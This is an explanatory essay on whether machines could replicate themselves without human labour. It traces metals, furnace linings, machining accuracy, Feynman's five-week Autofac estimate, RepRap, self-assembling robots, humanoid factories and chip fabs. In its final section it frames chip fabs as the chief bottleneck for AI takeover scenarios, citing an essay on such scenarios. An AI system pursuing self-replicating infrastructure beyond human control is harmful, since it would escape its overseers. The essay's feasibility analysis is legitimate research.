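Copper ore usually contains less than 1 percent copper. CRU estimates that a humanoid robot needs 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. If the ore is half a percent copper, that would take at least 0.8 to 1.6 tonnes of ore, plus the waste rock around it. Plants grind the ore and mix it with water and organic chemicals that make the copper minerals cling to air bubbles. They skim off the froth and smelt it to remove iron and sulphur. They then refine the copper with an electric current, because small impurities raise the metal's electrical resistance.

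Aluminium wire is a more practical substitute for copper than the nickel wire that Ellery proposes for the Moon. It has about 1.6 times the resistance of copper wire of the same thickness, compared with four times for nickel, and weighs less than a third as much as copper. Motors wound with aluminium have to be somewhat larger, and joints need care because the metal quickly forms an insulating skin.

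Aluminium's own process chain leads back to oil. A refinery dissolves bauxite ore in hot caustic soda to extract pure aluminium oxide. A smelter then dissolves the oxide in a molten fluoride salt at about 960°C and passes a large current through it, using carbon anodes that burn away as they collect the oxygen:

2Al₂O₃ + 3C → 4Al + 3CO₂

The equation requires a third of a kilogram of carbon per kilogram of aluminium, and real smelters use about 0.4 kilograms. They also use about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, five times as much as it takes to make the hydrogen for a kilogram of iron. CRU's humanoid contains 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium. Smelting that much would take 240 to 350 kilowatt-hours and 7 to 10 kilograms of anode.

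Anode makers use petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and bind it with coal-tar pitch. Charcoal contains more ash, which would contaminate the metal. Companies have tested anodes that give off oxygen instead of burning, but these need a higher voltage and have not replaced carbon in ordinary smelting. Today's aluminium industry therefore depends on oil refineries, so any comparison of how hard metals and oils are to make should include these anodes. Machines could avoid the problem by building robots with steel frames, but the robots would be heavier and need stronger motors.

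Alloying elements are needed in smaller quantities but require more mines. High-speed steel typically contains about 4 percent chromium, 2 percent vanadium and 10 percent or more of tungsten and molybdenum combined. The standard steel for ball bearings contains about 1.5 percent chromium. Smelters reduce chromium ore with carbon in electric furnaces. Molybdenum is often a by-product of copper mining, and vanadium often comes from the slag of certain iron ores. Tungsten goes through several chemical purification steps before hydrogen reduces it to powder.

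Ordinary industry builds separate plants for special steels. voestalpine designed its €350 million works at Kapfenberg to make 205,000 tonnes a year for aircraft, oil and gas equipment, and toolmaking. A self-replicating system could postpone building such a plant by using cutting tools made of plain carbon steel. It could also keep alloy scrap separate and remelt it, reusing the tungsten from worn tools in new ones. But recycling only maintains the existing stock, and every additional machine needs new metal. Chromium and nickel are the alloying metals needed in the largest amounts by weight, because some machine tools contain stainless steel.

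Neodymium magnets take the most steps to make of these metal products. Rare earth elements occur together in ores and react almost identically. To separate them, a plant dissolves the ore concentrate and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up some of the elements slightly more readily than others. Each round changes the proportions only a little, so separation plants use hundreds of stages. Other plants turn the purified oxide into metal in a molten salt and alloy it with iron and boron. They then grind the alloy to a fine powder, align the grains in a magnetic field, press the powder into a block and bake it. The block then needs a coating against corrosion and a strong magnetic pulse to magnetise it.

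Some of that chain is avoidable. Magnet makers often leave neodymium mixed with praseodymium, the element it most resembles chemically, which avoids one of the hardest separations. Motors that stay cool can also use magnets without dysprosium. Ferrite magnets, which are baked ceramics of iron oxide with strontium or barium, need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy by volume as neodymium magnets.

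Many industrial motors contain no permanent magnets and use only electrical steel and copper or aluminium windings. They suit a lathe or a pump, where extra weight matters little. In a robot arm, each joint has to carry the motors further out, so heavier motors near the hand require stronger ones near the shoulder. A system could therefore stop using neodymium magnets early if its robots could be slower or bulkier.

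### How much of the work machines already do

Hauling is the most automated part of mining. Komatsu launched the first commercial driverless system in 2008 and has since deployed it on 1,000 of its largest trucks, according to Resources Review. In July 2026 GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines, including some that were equipped to run without drivers but still used them. A year earlier, Mining Technology had reported 3,832 and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. China accounts for about 95 percent of the increase between the two counts, and its largest fleets work in coal mines.

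The same technology works in metal mines. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 trucks of different makes, converted to run without drivers, have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. The first 100 million tonnes took over three years, and the latest 100 million took five months. If all 78 trucks ran the whole five months, each moved about 8,500 tonnes a day. At Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, all 33 driverless trucks have been running since August 2025. Skillings reports that seven staffed trucks kept working in a separate area during the changeover.

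The Chinese supplier CiDi claims that one person remotely supervises about 100 trucks at some sites. Pitts cautions that the ratio depends on the mine's layout, traffic and communications, and on how often something unusual happens. The ratio also leaves out the people who repair the trucks and roads.

Other mining jobs are less automated. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted only 426 autonomous drills worldwide. Automation is also concentrated in a few mines. Mining Technology reports that ten of the almost 300 mines with driverless or remotely operated equipment have 30 percent of the machines. Even at highly automated companies, simple tasks can remain manual. S&P Global (2023) showed workers cleaning solar panels by hand at one of BHP's iron ore mines, a job that miners hoped to give to robots.

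Concentrators, furnaces and rolling mills already move material continuously under computer control, with operators in control rooms. HYBRIT ran its shaft furnace around the clock for six to eight weeks at a time. voestalpine (2017) called its new €140 million wire rod mill at Donawitz "fully automated" and planned to produce 550,000 tonnes a year there. The company's later description of its wire rod business lists automatic cranes, software that directs the flow of material and a huge coil warehouse, but also forklifts with satellite navigation.

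"Fully automated" describes a mill only during normal production. People still change worn rolls and guides, clear jammed bars, and rebuild the mill when its task changes. The Donawitz mill was designed for square billets 150 millimetres across. The plantmaker Danieli is now rebuilding it to take 180-millimetre billets and is due to finish by early 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *Voestalpine subsidiary commissions Danieli for wire rod mill upgrade* (2025). A system without human suppliers would have to do this rebuilding as well as the operators' work.

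### Furnace linings and Marinko's objections

Furnaces also need new linings. Molten steel, at about 1,600°C, would destroy a bare steel vessel, so steelmakers line theirs with refractories, materials that withstand heat and chemical attack. Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who has worked in industrial process engineering, calls them "the forgotten enabling technology of civilization" in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). He argues that designers of self-copying spacecraft gloss over in a single sentence how hard it is to make metal.

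His objection about concentrating ore applies mainly in space. Industrial methods let heavy grains sink, float minerals in water or burn off impurities in air, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no liquid water or air. Its dust is also fine, sticky and electrically charged, which hampers magnetic and electrostatic separation. Readers of Marinko suggested spinning the plant to imitate gravity and starting from asteroids that are already nickel-iron metal. Earth has gravity, water and air, and geological processes have already concentrated many of its ores. Copper and rare earths still need a great deal of grinding, chemicals and waste storage, but industry already handles this routinely.

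The same distinction applies to his demand for fully closed chemical cycles. A probe has to avoid losing water or gas, but a factory on Earth can draw both from its surroundings and release some waste. Pollution would still limit a system that grew very large.

The argument about linings holds on Earth too. Makers bake refractory bricks in a furnace that itself needs a lining, so Marinko sees a chicken-and-egg problem. He knows of no study that has solved it in terms of actual process steps. The seed avoids the problem at the start because its first furnaces arrive already lined. Those furnaces must then produce replacement linings for themselves and new linings for later furnaces.

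Producers can also make refractory material without a finished lining. To make fused magnesia, a common ingredient of furnace bricks, they melt the middle of a heap of magnesia with an electric arc, and the unmelted outer layer serves as the container. Early ironmakers lined their furnaces with natural clay and sandstone. Machines on Earth could therefore make their first linings without already having a lined furnace, but this adds a magnesia source, a kiln and a brick press to the list of plants. Many modern bricks also contain graphite and a binder of pitch or resin. Bricks without these resist slag less well in the hottest parts of a steel furnace.

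Steelmakers use roughly 10 kilograms of refractories (heat-resistant furnace linings) per tonne of steel, or about 0.6 kilograms for an Autofac package. Feynman's starter pack of about a kilogram includes furnace clay for the Autofac's own oven but nothing for the steel mill. If people also had to supply the mill's linings, the imports for each copy would rise by more than half.

Installing the bricks takes more judgement than making them. When a lining wears thin, a crew lets the vessel cool, breaks out the damaged bricks, checks what remains and lays new bricks to fit the unevenly worn surface. Machines can break out old bricks and spray on patches, but people usually decide where to do so and finish the job. A small mill could make this easier for robots by melting steel in a removable crucible. When the crucible wore out, a robot would replace the whole thing instead of laying bricks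 inside a furnace.

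## Making parts and assembling machines

Feynman's steel mill would deliver castings, plates and rods. A machine shop would then have to cut these into parts accurate enough to fit together, and people or robots would have to assemble the parts into machines.

### What a machine shop can make

In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA headquarters, studied whether a machine shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reproduce much of his report, which goes through the shop machine by machine. A lathe turns metal against a cutting tool to make round parts and screw threads. A jig borer drills accurately spaced holes. A milling machine moves metal past a spinning cutter to make flat faces and grooves. Presses bend and punch sheet metal, and grinders sharpen tools. Most of the metal parts in these machines combine these shapes.

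Bradley's test was to list every part of every machine in the shop, along with any jigs and supports. If the shop can make everything on the list, then with enough material, energy and skilled operation it can make another shop. He concluded that a shop with knowledgeable operators could pass. One of his examples, a manufacturer of farm and paper machinery in the fairly remote town of Muncy, Pennsylvania, had its own toolmaking and repair shop. He thought the factory could duplicate itself with human help, except perhaps for the foundry. Hobbyists have also built entire lathes and milling machines with simpler tools.

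The shop would still need outside supplies. Bradley lists power, drive belts or electric motors, abrasives, heating for the furnace, and steel stock. He wanted mobile manipulators to replace the operators, and he expected to import the manipulators' computer chips.

An engineer who commented on Feynman's post doubts that ordinary cutting tools are enough even for the metal parts, and expects that a self-copying shop would also need machines that remove metal with electric sparks or electrochemistry. One part that might need them is a wire-drawing die, a block with a small hole through which a machine pulls wire to make it thinner. Wire makers once used hardened steel dies, which a shop can drill while the steel is soft, but these wear out faster than modern carbide or diamond dies.

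Steel tools can cut steel because heat treatment makes the tool harder than the steel it cuts. To make a drill, the shop cuts soft, annealed carbon steel to shape. It then heats the drill until it glows and cools it quickly, which makes the steel hard but brittle. Gentler reheating removes some of the brittleness, and a grinding wheel sharpens the edge. The finished drill can cut the soft steel for the next one. Bradley planned to do all this with a small furnace and a grinder. His shop and Feynman's both import the abrasive in the grinding wheel.

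### Keeping the copies accurate

Machine tools pass their errors on to the parts they make, so a lathe with a crooked bed makes crooked parts. If every copy were slightly worse than the machine that made it, the machines would soon stop working. Toolmakers avoid this with methods that produce surfaces and screws more accurate than those in the machines they started with. Feynman dates these methods to between 1750 and 1840, and says Autofacs would have to apply them a little in every generation.

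One method makes flat plates. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reproduces the English toolmaker's own account of how he did it in the 1830s. Whitworth spread colouring thinly on one roughly flat plate and rubbed another against it. The colour marked the high spots, which he removed with a scraper, and he repeated this until the plates matched. But two plates can match without being flat, because a hollow one fits a bulging one. Whitworth therefore used three plates and matched every pair. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the three plates at corresponding points, measured from a perfect plane. If every pair fits, then

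*a* + *b* = 0,  *b* + *c* = 0,  *a* + *c* = 0

The first two equations give *a* = *c*. The third then makes both zero, so *b* is also zero and all three plates are flat.

Earlier toolmakers had finished their plates by grinding, but according to the engineering institution IMechE, the grinding powder could spread an error from one plate to the other. A scraper removes metal only from the marked spots. According to the Linda Hall Library, Henry Maudslay, who had employed Whitworth in London, could make surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. Whitworth's surfaces were therefore accurate to about a quarter of a micrometre. The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* indicates that Maudslay had the idea of matching plates in threes before Whitworth did.

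Three plates can fit together in pairs without being flat, as *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* explains with three marked sheets of paper. This happens when the plates are identical saddles, each with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning one plate face down onto another puts its high corners over the other's low ones. The equations don't cover this case because turning a plate over pairs each point with a different point on the other plate. Giving one plate a quarter turn puts high corners against high corners and exposes the error.

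Once a shop has a true plate, it can check others against it. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 paper, describes how toolmakers scraped or lapped (rubbed with a fine abrasive) the flat "ways" along which the parts of precise instruments slide. Machine tools have similar ways, so scraping or lapping can make a lathe's bed straighter than that of the machine that rough-cut it.

Screws need a different method. A lathe cuts threads by moving its tool along a long lead screw, so any unevenness in that screw reappears in every screw the lathe cuts. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 4)* quotes a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman described a remedy. A machinist laps the screw with a split nut, running it back and forth and reversing it. The nut grips many turns of the thread at once, so it rubs hardest where the spacing differs from the average, and the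 spacing gradually evens out.

An even thread can still have the wrong spacing. Parts from different machines fit together only if all the machines use the same unit of length, which usually comes from gauge blocks or callipers bought from a specialist. These are still imports, though they weigh little and last a long time.

Richard Feynman described workshops that build smaller workshops, and he thought each would have to restore its accuracy before building the next. The Autofac has the same problem. If a full-size bearing needs a gap of 10 micrometres, a copy at one-fifth scale needs 2 micrometres. Carl Feynman says he chose not to go smaller to avoid techniques that only watchmakers use. Even at this size, the robot would spend some of its time scraping, lapping and checking.

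### Feynman's five-week estimate

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman starts with the weight and price of the machines in an ordinary shop. He subtracts the cost of the materials, treating the machines as mostly steel, and assumes that the rest of the price paid for labour. The result is about a year of one machinist's work, and a professional machinist whom he asked gave a similar figure. Feynman then makes three adjustments:

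1 year × 1/5 (smaller machines) × 1/4 (no nights or weekends off) × 2 (clumsier than a person) = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

The one-year figure is too high in one respect, because the price also covers transport, marketing and profit. If these made up half of what Feynman counts as labour, it would fall to under three weeks. But the price also reflects the efficiency of specialist factories, which make bearings, motors and screws by the million, and a general shop would take longer to make each one. Feynman allows for some of this by giving the Autofac attachments for winding motors and grinding bearing balls, and he says he may have forgotten other machines that save a lot of labour.

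As another check, a working year of 2,000 hours would allow 12 minutes for each of 10,000 parts, including cutting, measuring and fitting. But a single ordinary machine tool has tens of thousands of parts, and the Autofac contains several machines, so Feynman's designs would have to use far fewer parts than current ones. He saves some parts by having the robot do jobs that would otherwise need a motor, such as pulling the lever of the press.

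The factor of one-fifth comes from geometry. If the tool moves at the same speed, a cut one-fifth as long takes one-fifth of the time. The tool removes metal at 1/25 of the full-size rate, because each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, but the part has only 1/125 of the volume. The machine also weighs 1/125 as much, so it needs five times as much cutting power per kilogram. This is one reason the motors take up a larger share of a small machine.

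Some jobs don't get faster with size. Software takes just as long to diagnose why a part doesn't fit, and a drop of paint takes just as long to dry. If such jobs made up 30 percent of the machinist's year, the factor would be 0.7/5 + 0.3 = 0.44 instead of 0.2, and the copy would take more than twice as long to make.

The factor of one-quarter leaves little room for stoppages. At one-fifth of the time and half the speed, the job takes 800 working hours. Five weeks and a day contain about 875 hours, so the Autofac would have to work about 91 percent of the time. The factor of two for clumsiness is a guess. In 2026 most humanoid robots still couldn't do much useful work, according to a study of robot production by the research organisation Epoch AI.

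The table below shows how the estimate changes with less favourable assumptions, which are illustrative.

| Assumption | Time per copy |
|---|---|
| Feynman's figures | 5 weeks |
| The machines work 60 percent of the time | 8 weeks |
| Building the shop takes two machinist-years | 10 weeks |
| 30 percent of the work doesn't speed up with smaller size | 11 weeks |
| The robot takes five times as long as a person | 13 weeks |
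| All four changes together | 87 weeks |

No single change ruins the plan. But an Autofac that takes five weeks to copy itself becomes about a thousand in a year, while one that takes 87 weeks doesn't finish its first copy in that time. All of these times assume that castings and finished electronics are supplied, so they leave out the work of making them.

### How long machining can run alone

The engineer who raised the problem of dies also describes a company that had tried for more than ten years to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells combined machine tools, parts washers, and coordinate measuring machines, which touch a part at many points to check its dimensions. The cells often ran for six hours or more without human help, although some needed frequent attention.

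People regularly had to step in because tools wore out. Once or twice a shift, an operator used a screwdriver to change the carbide cutting edges, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. If the machine made nothing useful during that time, it lost between 6 and 25 percent of an eight-hour shift. That alone could use up the 9 percent that Feynman's estimate allows for all stoppages. Steel cutting edges would need changing more often than carbide ones at the same cutting speed.

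Long, stringy metal chips could tangle around the tool and need clearing every 15 minutes. Other chips got between the part and the fixture that clamped it, so the part sat slightly crooked and the tool cut in the wrong place. If a part was dirty when the machine measured it, the system made a wrong correction and spoiled the next one or two parts.

Other stoppages started in the office. The software once lost the measurements for a whole production run, so staff had to measure 100 parts again. Sometimes nobody had prepared the cutting instructions for the next job, or an employee hadn't checked them and the tool crashed. Driverless carts meant to move parts between the cells stood unused for more than a decade. Even so, the engineer says that the automated cells produced more than manual ones and that the company made a lot of money.

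This is one person's recollection of one company, but it fits the history of Fanuc's 1981 robot plant. In both cases, people were on site for part of the day to prepare the next unattended run. A factory can save a lot of labour this way, but it still needs people.

Feynman replies that a mobile pair of robot arms could do all the manual jobs on the engineer's list, and that programmers could fix each software fault once for all the Autofacs. He is less sure about problems that the AI can't solve without asking a person. If the Autofacs double every five weeks and the number of human helpers stays the same, each Autofac's requests for help must halve every five weeks. If each Autofac made one request an hour at the start, then after ten doublings it could make only one about every six weeks, which is longer than it takes to make a copy. Feynman calls this "a hope and only a hope".

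The Autofac's work also differs from that of the company's cells, which could make hundreds of identical parts once an operator had set them up. An Autofac needs only a few of each part for a copy, so it would change jobs constantly, and each change means new clamping, new tools and a first part to check. But every Autofac makes the same set of parts, so once one has a reliable procedure for a part, the others can use it, an advantage that a shop with changing customers doesn't have.

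### A printer that makes some of its own parts

The most widely copied machine that makes some of its own parts is the RepRap, a plastic printer from a project Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2004. The computer-controlled machine melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain in *RepRap* that they chose printing over machining partly because it needs very little force. A milling machine needs a heavy cast base to resist cutting forces and vibration, which is hard for the machine to make. The printer needs only a light frame of threaded steel rods and printed plastic joints.

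The first copy was ready in May 2008. The parent had printed all of its plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the child then made for itself in about 20 minutes. The child was as accurate as its parent because people could adjust it with screws, using measurements from digital callipers, which the printer can't make.

RepRap's makers say it makes 48 percent of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73 percent of all the parts, so including them reduces the share to 13 percent. The first version weighed 14 kilograms and contained 1.2 litres of printed parts, which would weigh about 1.5 kilograms, or 11 percent of the machine, even if they were solid plastic. People also supplied the motors, electronics, belts, rods, heater and plastic filament, and assembled the machine.

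Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, expected that a redesign could raise the printer's self-made share from 48 percent to 67. With extra print heads for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic, it might reach 94. He thought the printer was unlikely to make its motors, cables, heating element and some of its electronics until the far future. The remaining 6 percent would therefore include everything that moves or heats the machine. Some users raised the second version's share from 48 to 57 percent without giving it any new ability, by replacing its ball bearings with plain ones.

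Bowyer hoped that the printers would multiply quickly. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) quotes his comparison with a moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. If a RepRap and all its copies each made one comb and one new printer a day, after 18 days there would be about 262,000 printers (2¹⁸), which would make more combs a day than the moulding machine.

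The number of machines did grow fast at first, from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. It doubled about ten times, or once every three months, although printing a set of parts takes only about three days. But Jones and colleagues can't say how many of the 4,500 came from other RepRaps. Some were laser-cut printers from commercial companies, which couldn't make a significant share of their own parts. The team's lower estimate of 3,000 machines comes from sales of electronics kits, which builders had to buy unless they made the electronics by hand. By 2016 Hackaday doubted that the number of RepRaps would ever grow exponentially, but thought that the number and quality of designs could.

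Jones and colleagues didn't see the printer's need for people as a failure. They compare it to clover, which relies on bees to reproduce and provides them with nectar. People assemble the printer and get useful objects in return. This arrangement makes sense for a household machine, but it gives little evidence about machines that have to multiply without people.

### Robots that assemble their own copies

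Other researchers have worked on assembly but not on making parts. The most recent example is *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University. It describes robots built from identical modules. Each module has two hollow triangular segments, two motor-driven joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. A five-module robot, called a "seal", moves towards five loose modules and picks them up one by one with its magnets. These modules then fold into a second seal, and a programmed movement pulls the two robots apart.

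A person steered the seal with commands to step forward or turn, and judged by eye whether each module had attached. The process worked once with the seal and once with a smaller three-module robot. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a copy can make another copy.

The table gives this experiment alongside earlier ones, using the summary in Jones and colleagues' paper.

| System | Supplied ready-made | Result |
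|---|---|---|
| Robot arm by Moses (2002) | 16 kinds of snap-together part | Too flexible to finish a copy without outside help |
| Robot by Suthakorn and colleagues (2003) | Robot subassemblies and three assembly stations | Assembled a copy in 135 seconds |
| Cubes by Zykov and colleagues (2005) | Motorised half-cubes with electromagnets | A stack of cubes built another stack |
| Seal by Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Complete modules with motors, battery and computer | Built one copy under human control |

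Assembly was easiest for the robots whose parts were the most finished. Putting together five modules with magnets takes little accuracy because the magnets pull them into place. Moses used simpler parts, and his machine wasn't stiff enough to assemble them reliably. Prepared surroundings also help. The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a LEGO robot that relied on fixtures in the assembly area to hold parts while it built a replica. Freitas and Merkle report that a LEGO factory at the University of Massachusetts could assemble toy cars in seven steps but couldn't build another factory.

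Freitas and Merkle also describe a proposal by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for closing this gap gradually. Researchers would start with a robot that copies itself from a few complex parts. They would then double the number of parts, make each part half as complex, and try again. Going from the seal's five modules to the 10,000 or more components of a humanoid would take about 11 doublings. Experiments since 2002 don't show steady progress toward simpler parts, because the 2026 robot uses modules that are at least as complete as those of 2005.

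### Factories that build robots

Commercial robot factories handle real parts in large numbers, but they buy many of those parts and employ people to assemble them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year with 500 staff, or 20 robots per worker.

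Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars 8 months after construction began. Converting an existing car factory in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Much of this time goes into installing and testing equipment and getting the production process to work. Feynman's five weeks would have to include the same steps, for a much smaller shop.

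Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière expect that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run them. At RoboFab's planned number of workers per square foot, the plants would need nearly 800,000 people, so the estimate depends on large factories needing far fewer workers for their size.

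Most components are already plentiful. Industry makes tens of billions of bearings a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids. The main shortage is in high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, and four cycloidal ones, in which a disc rolls around inside a ring of pins. The limits follow from current production:

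3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

These figures assume that every such reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, so the real limit is lower. More complex hands would lower it further. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot.

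The limit should also rise, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre accuracy of chip plants. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase in output by 2030 a reasonable minimum. With very strong demand, they think an increase of 10 to 30 times is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots.

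A reducer is a good test of what a self-copying shop can make. Its gears are steel, so the material is no obstacle, but their teeth must be accurate to within micrometres. Here too, the shop can partly check its own work. The spaces between the teeth must add up to a full circle, so comparing them with one another reveals uneven spacing without an outside standard. Strain wave reducers, the compact type in many robot wrists and fingers, are harder to make because they contain a thin steel cup that must bend with every turn, millions of times, without cracking.

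A shop could accept looser gears, but the robot's hand would then move less precisely and be worse at assembling the next robot. The shop could also avoid reducers by driving the joints with oil pressure, though that would take more oil and seals.

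## Making chips and other electronics

A good machine shop can correct its own screws, gears and flat surfaces, but it can't make the chips that control its motors. A chip is a small piece of silicon covered with transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing, and with the metal wiring that connects them. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the transistors and wiring in layers. On the most advanced chips, the smallest features are a few dozen atoms wide, so a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

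### From quartz to a packaged chip

Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, so finding ore is easy. Smelters heat quartz (silicon dioxide) with coal, charcoal or wood chips in an electric arc furnace at about 2,000°C:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

This takes 11 to 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, slightly less than aluminium takes. The silicon is 98 to 99 percent pure, which is enough for metal alloys but not nearly enough for chips.

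To purify it further, a chemical plant turns the silicon into a liquid that it can distil. Ground silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, which boils at about 32°C:

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Tall columns distil the liquid repeatedly to remove compounds of boron, phosphorus and metals. The plant then vaporises the liquid, mixes the vapour with hydrogen and passes it over silicon rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100°C. Silicon builds up on the rods as "polysilicon", a mass of small crystals with at most about one foreign atom per billion.

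Transistors work best in a single crystal, because the boundaries between small crystals trap electric charge. A crystal puller melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible, dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up while turning it. The silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic pattern. The melt dissolves a little of the crucible, so the crucible must also be very pure. The crucible usually cracks as it cools, so each run needs a new one. Saws with diamond-coated wire then slice the crystal into wafers, and polishing machines smooth them.

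In the fab, each layer goes through a similar cycle. A reactor covers the wafer with a thin film, and a coating machine spins on photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, to project a reduced image onto the resist. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and a plasma etches the film underneath. Other machines fire boron or phosphorus atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, strip off the remaining resist, and clean and polish the wafer. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. Another plant then cuts the wafer into chips, attaches their electrical connections, seals them in plastic and tests them.

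| Product | Main machines | Purity or accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | Electric arc furnace | 98 to 99% pure |
| Polysilicon | Distillation columns, deposition reactor | About one foreign atom per billion, or fewer |
| Single crystal | Crystal puller | Unbroken atomic pattern |
| Wafer | Diamond wire saw, polisher | Smooth to less than a nanometre |
| Patterned layers | Deposition reactor, scanner, etcher, ion implanter | Layers aligned to within a few nanometres on advanced chips |
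| Packaged chip | Dicing saw, wire bonder, moulding press | Connections placed to within micrometres |

Chipmaking uses little silicon. The world used about 9 million 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, every month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*. Each weighs about 128 grams, so a year's supply weighs roughly 14,000 tonnes, about as much as the iron in the ore that voestalpine's Linz steelworks uses in a day. A self-replicating system would need even less silicon, but it would still need every machine in the table.

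### What people still do in a fab

The handling of wafers in fabs is highly automated. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers in closed plastic boxes from machine to machine. A robot arm takes the wafers out one at a time, and software routes each box to its next machine. Fabs have a strong reason to automate this work, because people shed skin and fibres that spoil chips.

People still maintain the machines, supply parts and look after the building's systems, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*. ITC.ua's *Samsung забастовка 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division employs 77,000 people and its rival SK hynix 35,000, though these totals include chip designers and office staff.

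A pay dispute at Samsung was a rough test of how much the fabs depend on their staff. On 23 April 2026, between 30,000 and 40,000 employees rallied at the company's Pyeongtaek plant. The union estimated that output fell 18.4 percent at the memory fabs and 58.1 percent on the lines that make chips to other companies' designs, according to 24tv.ua's *Компанія Samsung втратила 58% виробництва чипів за один день*. Memory fabs are more automated and make a few products in huge numbers.

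The estimates cover a single night shift, and Samsung neither confirmed nor denied them, as Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung* notes. One shift is too short to show how much a fab needs its maintenance crews, because many repairs can wait until morning. An 18 percent loss in one night does not rule out a complete stop after a few weeks.

Chip fabs run continuously, and shutting one down cleanly takes at least a week of preparation, according to Tech Times' *Samsung's 50,000-Worker Walkout Begins May 21* (2026). To prepare for a longer strike in May, Samsung started fewer new wafers a week ahead and put some machines on standby. Wafers abandoned partway through production, worth about $20,000 each, are lost. An unattended fab would need a way to shut itself down safely when something broke.

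Samsung is now trying to automate maintenance in its chip plants. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* compares the robots it is likely to develop to Dextro, which the toolmaker Lam Research launched in 2024 to clean and replace worn parts. Chip plants suit robots because the routes and equipment stay in known places. But parts and procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung has to standardise them first. It plans to test robots in 2027 and start using them in 2028, according to 이.

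Packaging is further along. Samsung claims that production staff fell by about 85 percent and breakdowns by nearly 90 percent on the packaging lines it has converted to run without people. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* points out that these lines are only a fraction of the total and the figures don't apply to the fabs that pattern the wafers. Samsung aims for entirely unstaffed chip plants by 2030.

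### The industries behind the fab

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* calls chip fabs "the main difficulty" in getting robots to build robots. Automating a fab would solve only part of that difficulty, because fabs buy their machines and materials from other industries.

Making the most advanced chips requires scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Inside the scanner, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Glass absorbs this light, so the scanner focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. One machine weighs about 180 tonnes, nearly twice as much as NASA's lunar seed, and contains more than 100,000 parts. ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers.

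ASML plans to raise its capacity for both EUV scanners and the most advanced older type by 30 percent in 2027 and another 30 percent in 2028. Its chief executive doesn't expect that to be enough, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Chip tools usually arrive 18 months to two years after the order. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, whereas Feynman hopes Autofacs will double in five weeks. Some of the delay is commercial caution, since ASML is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it assesses whether customers will be ready. Machines could expand production faster if unsold scanners weren't a financial risk, but they would also have to expand the suppliers of mirrors, lasers and vacuum parts.

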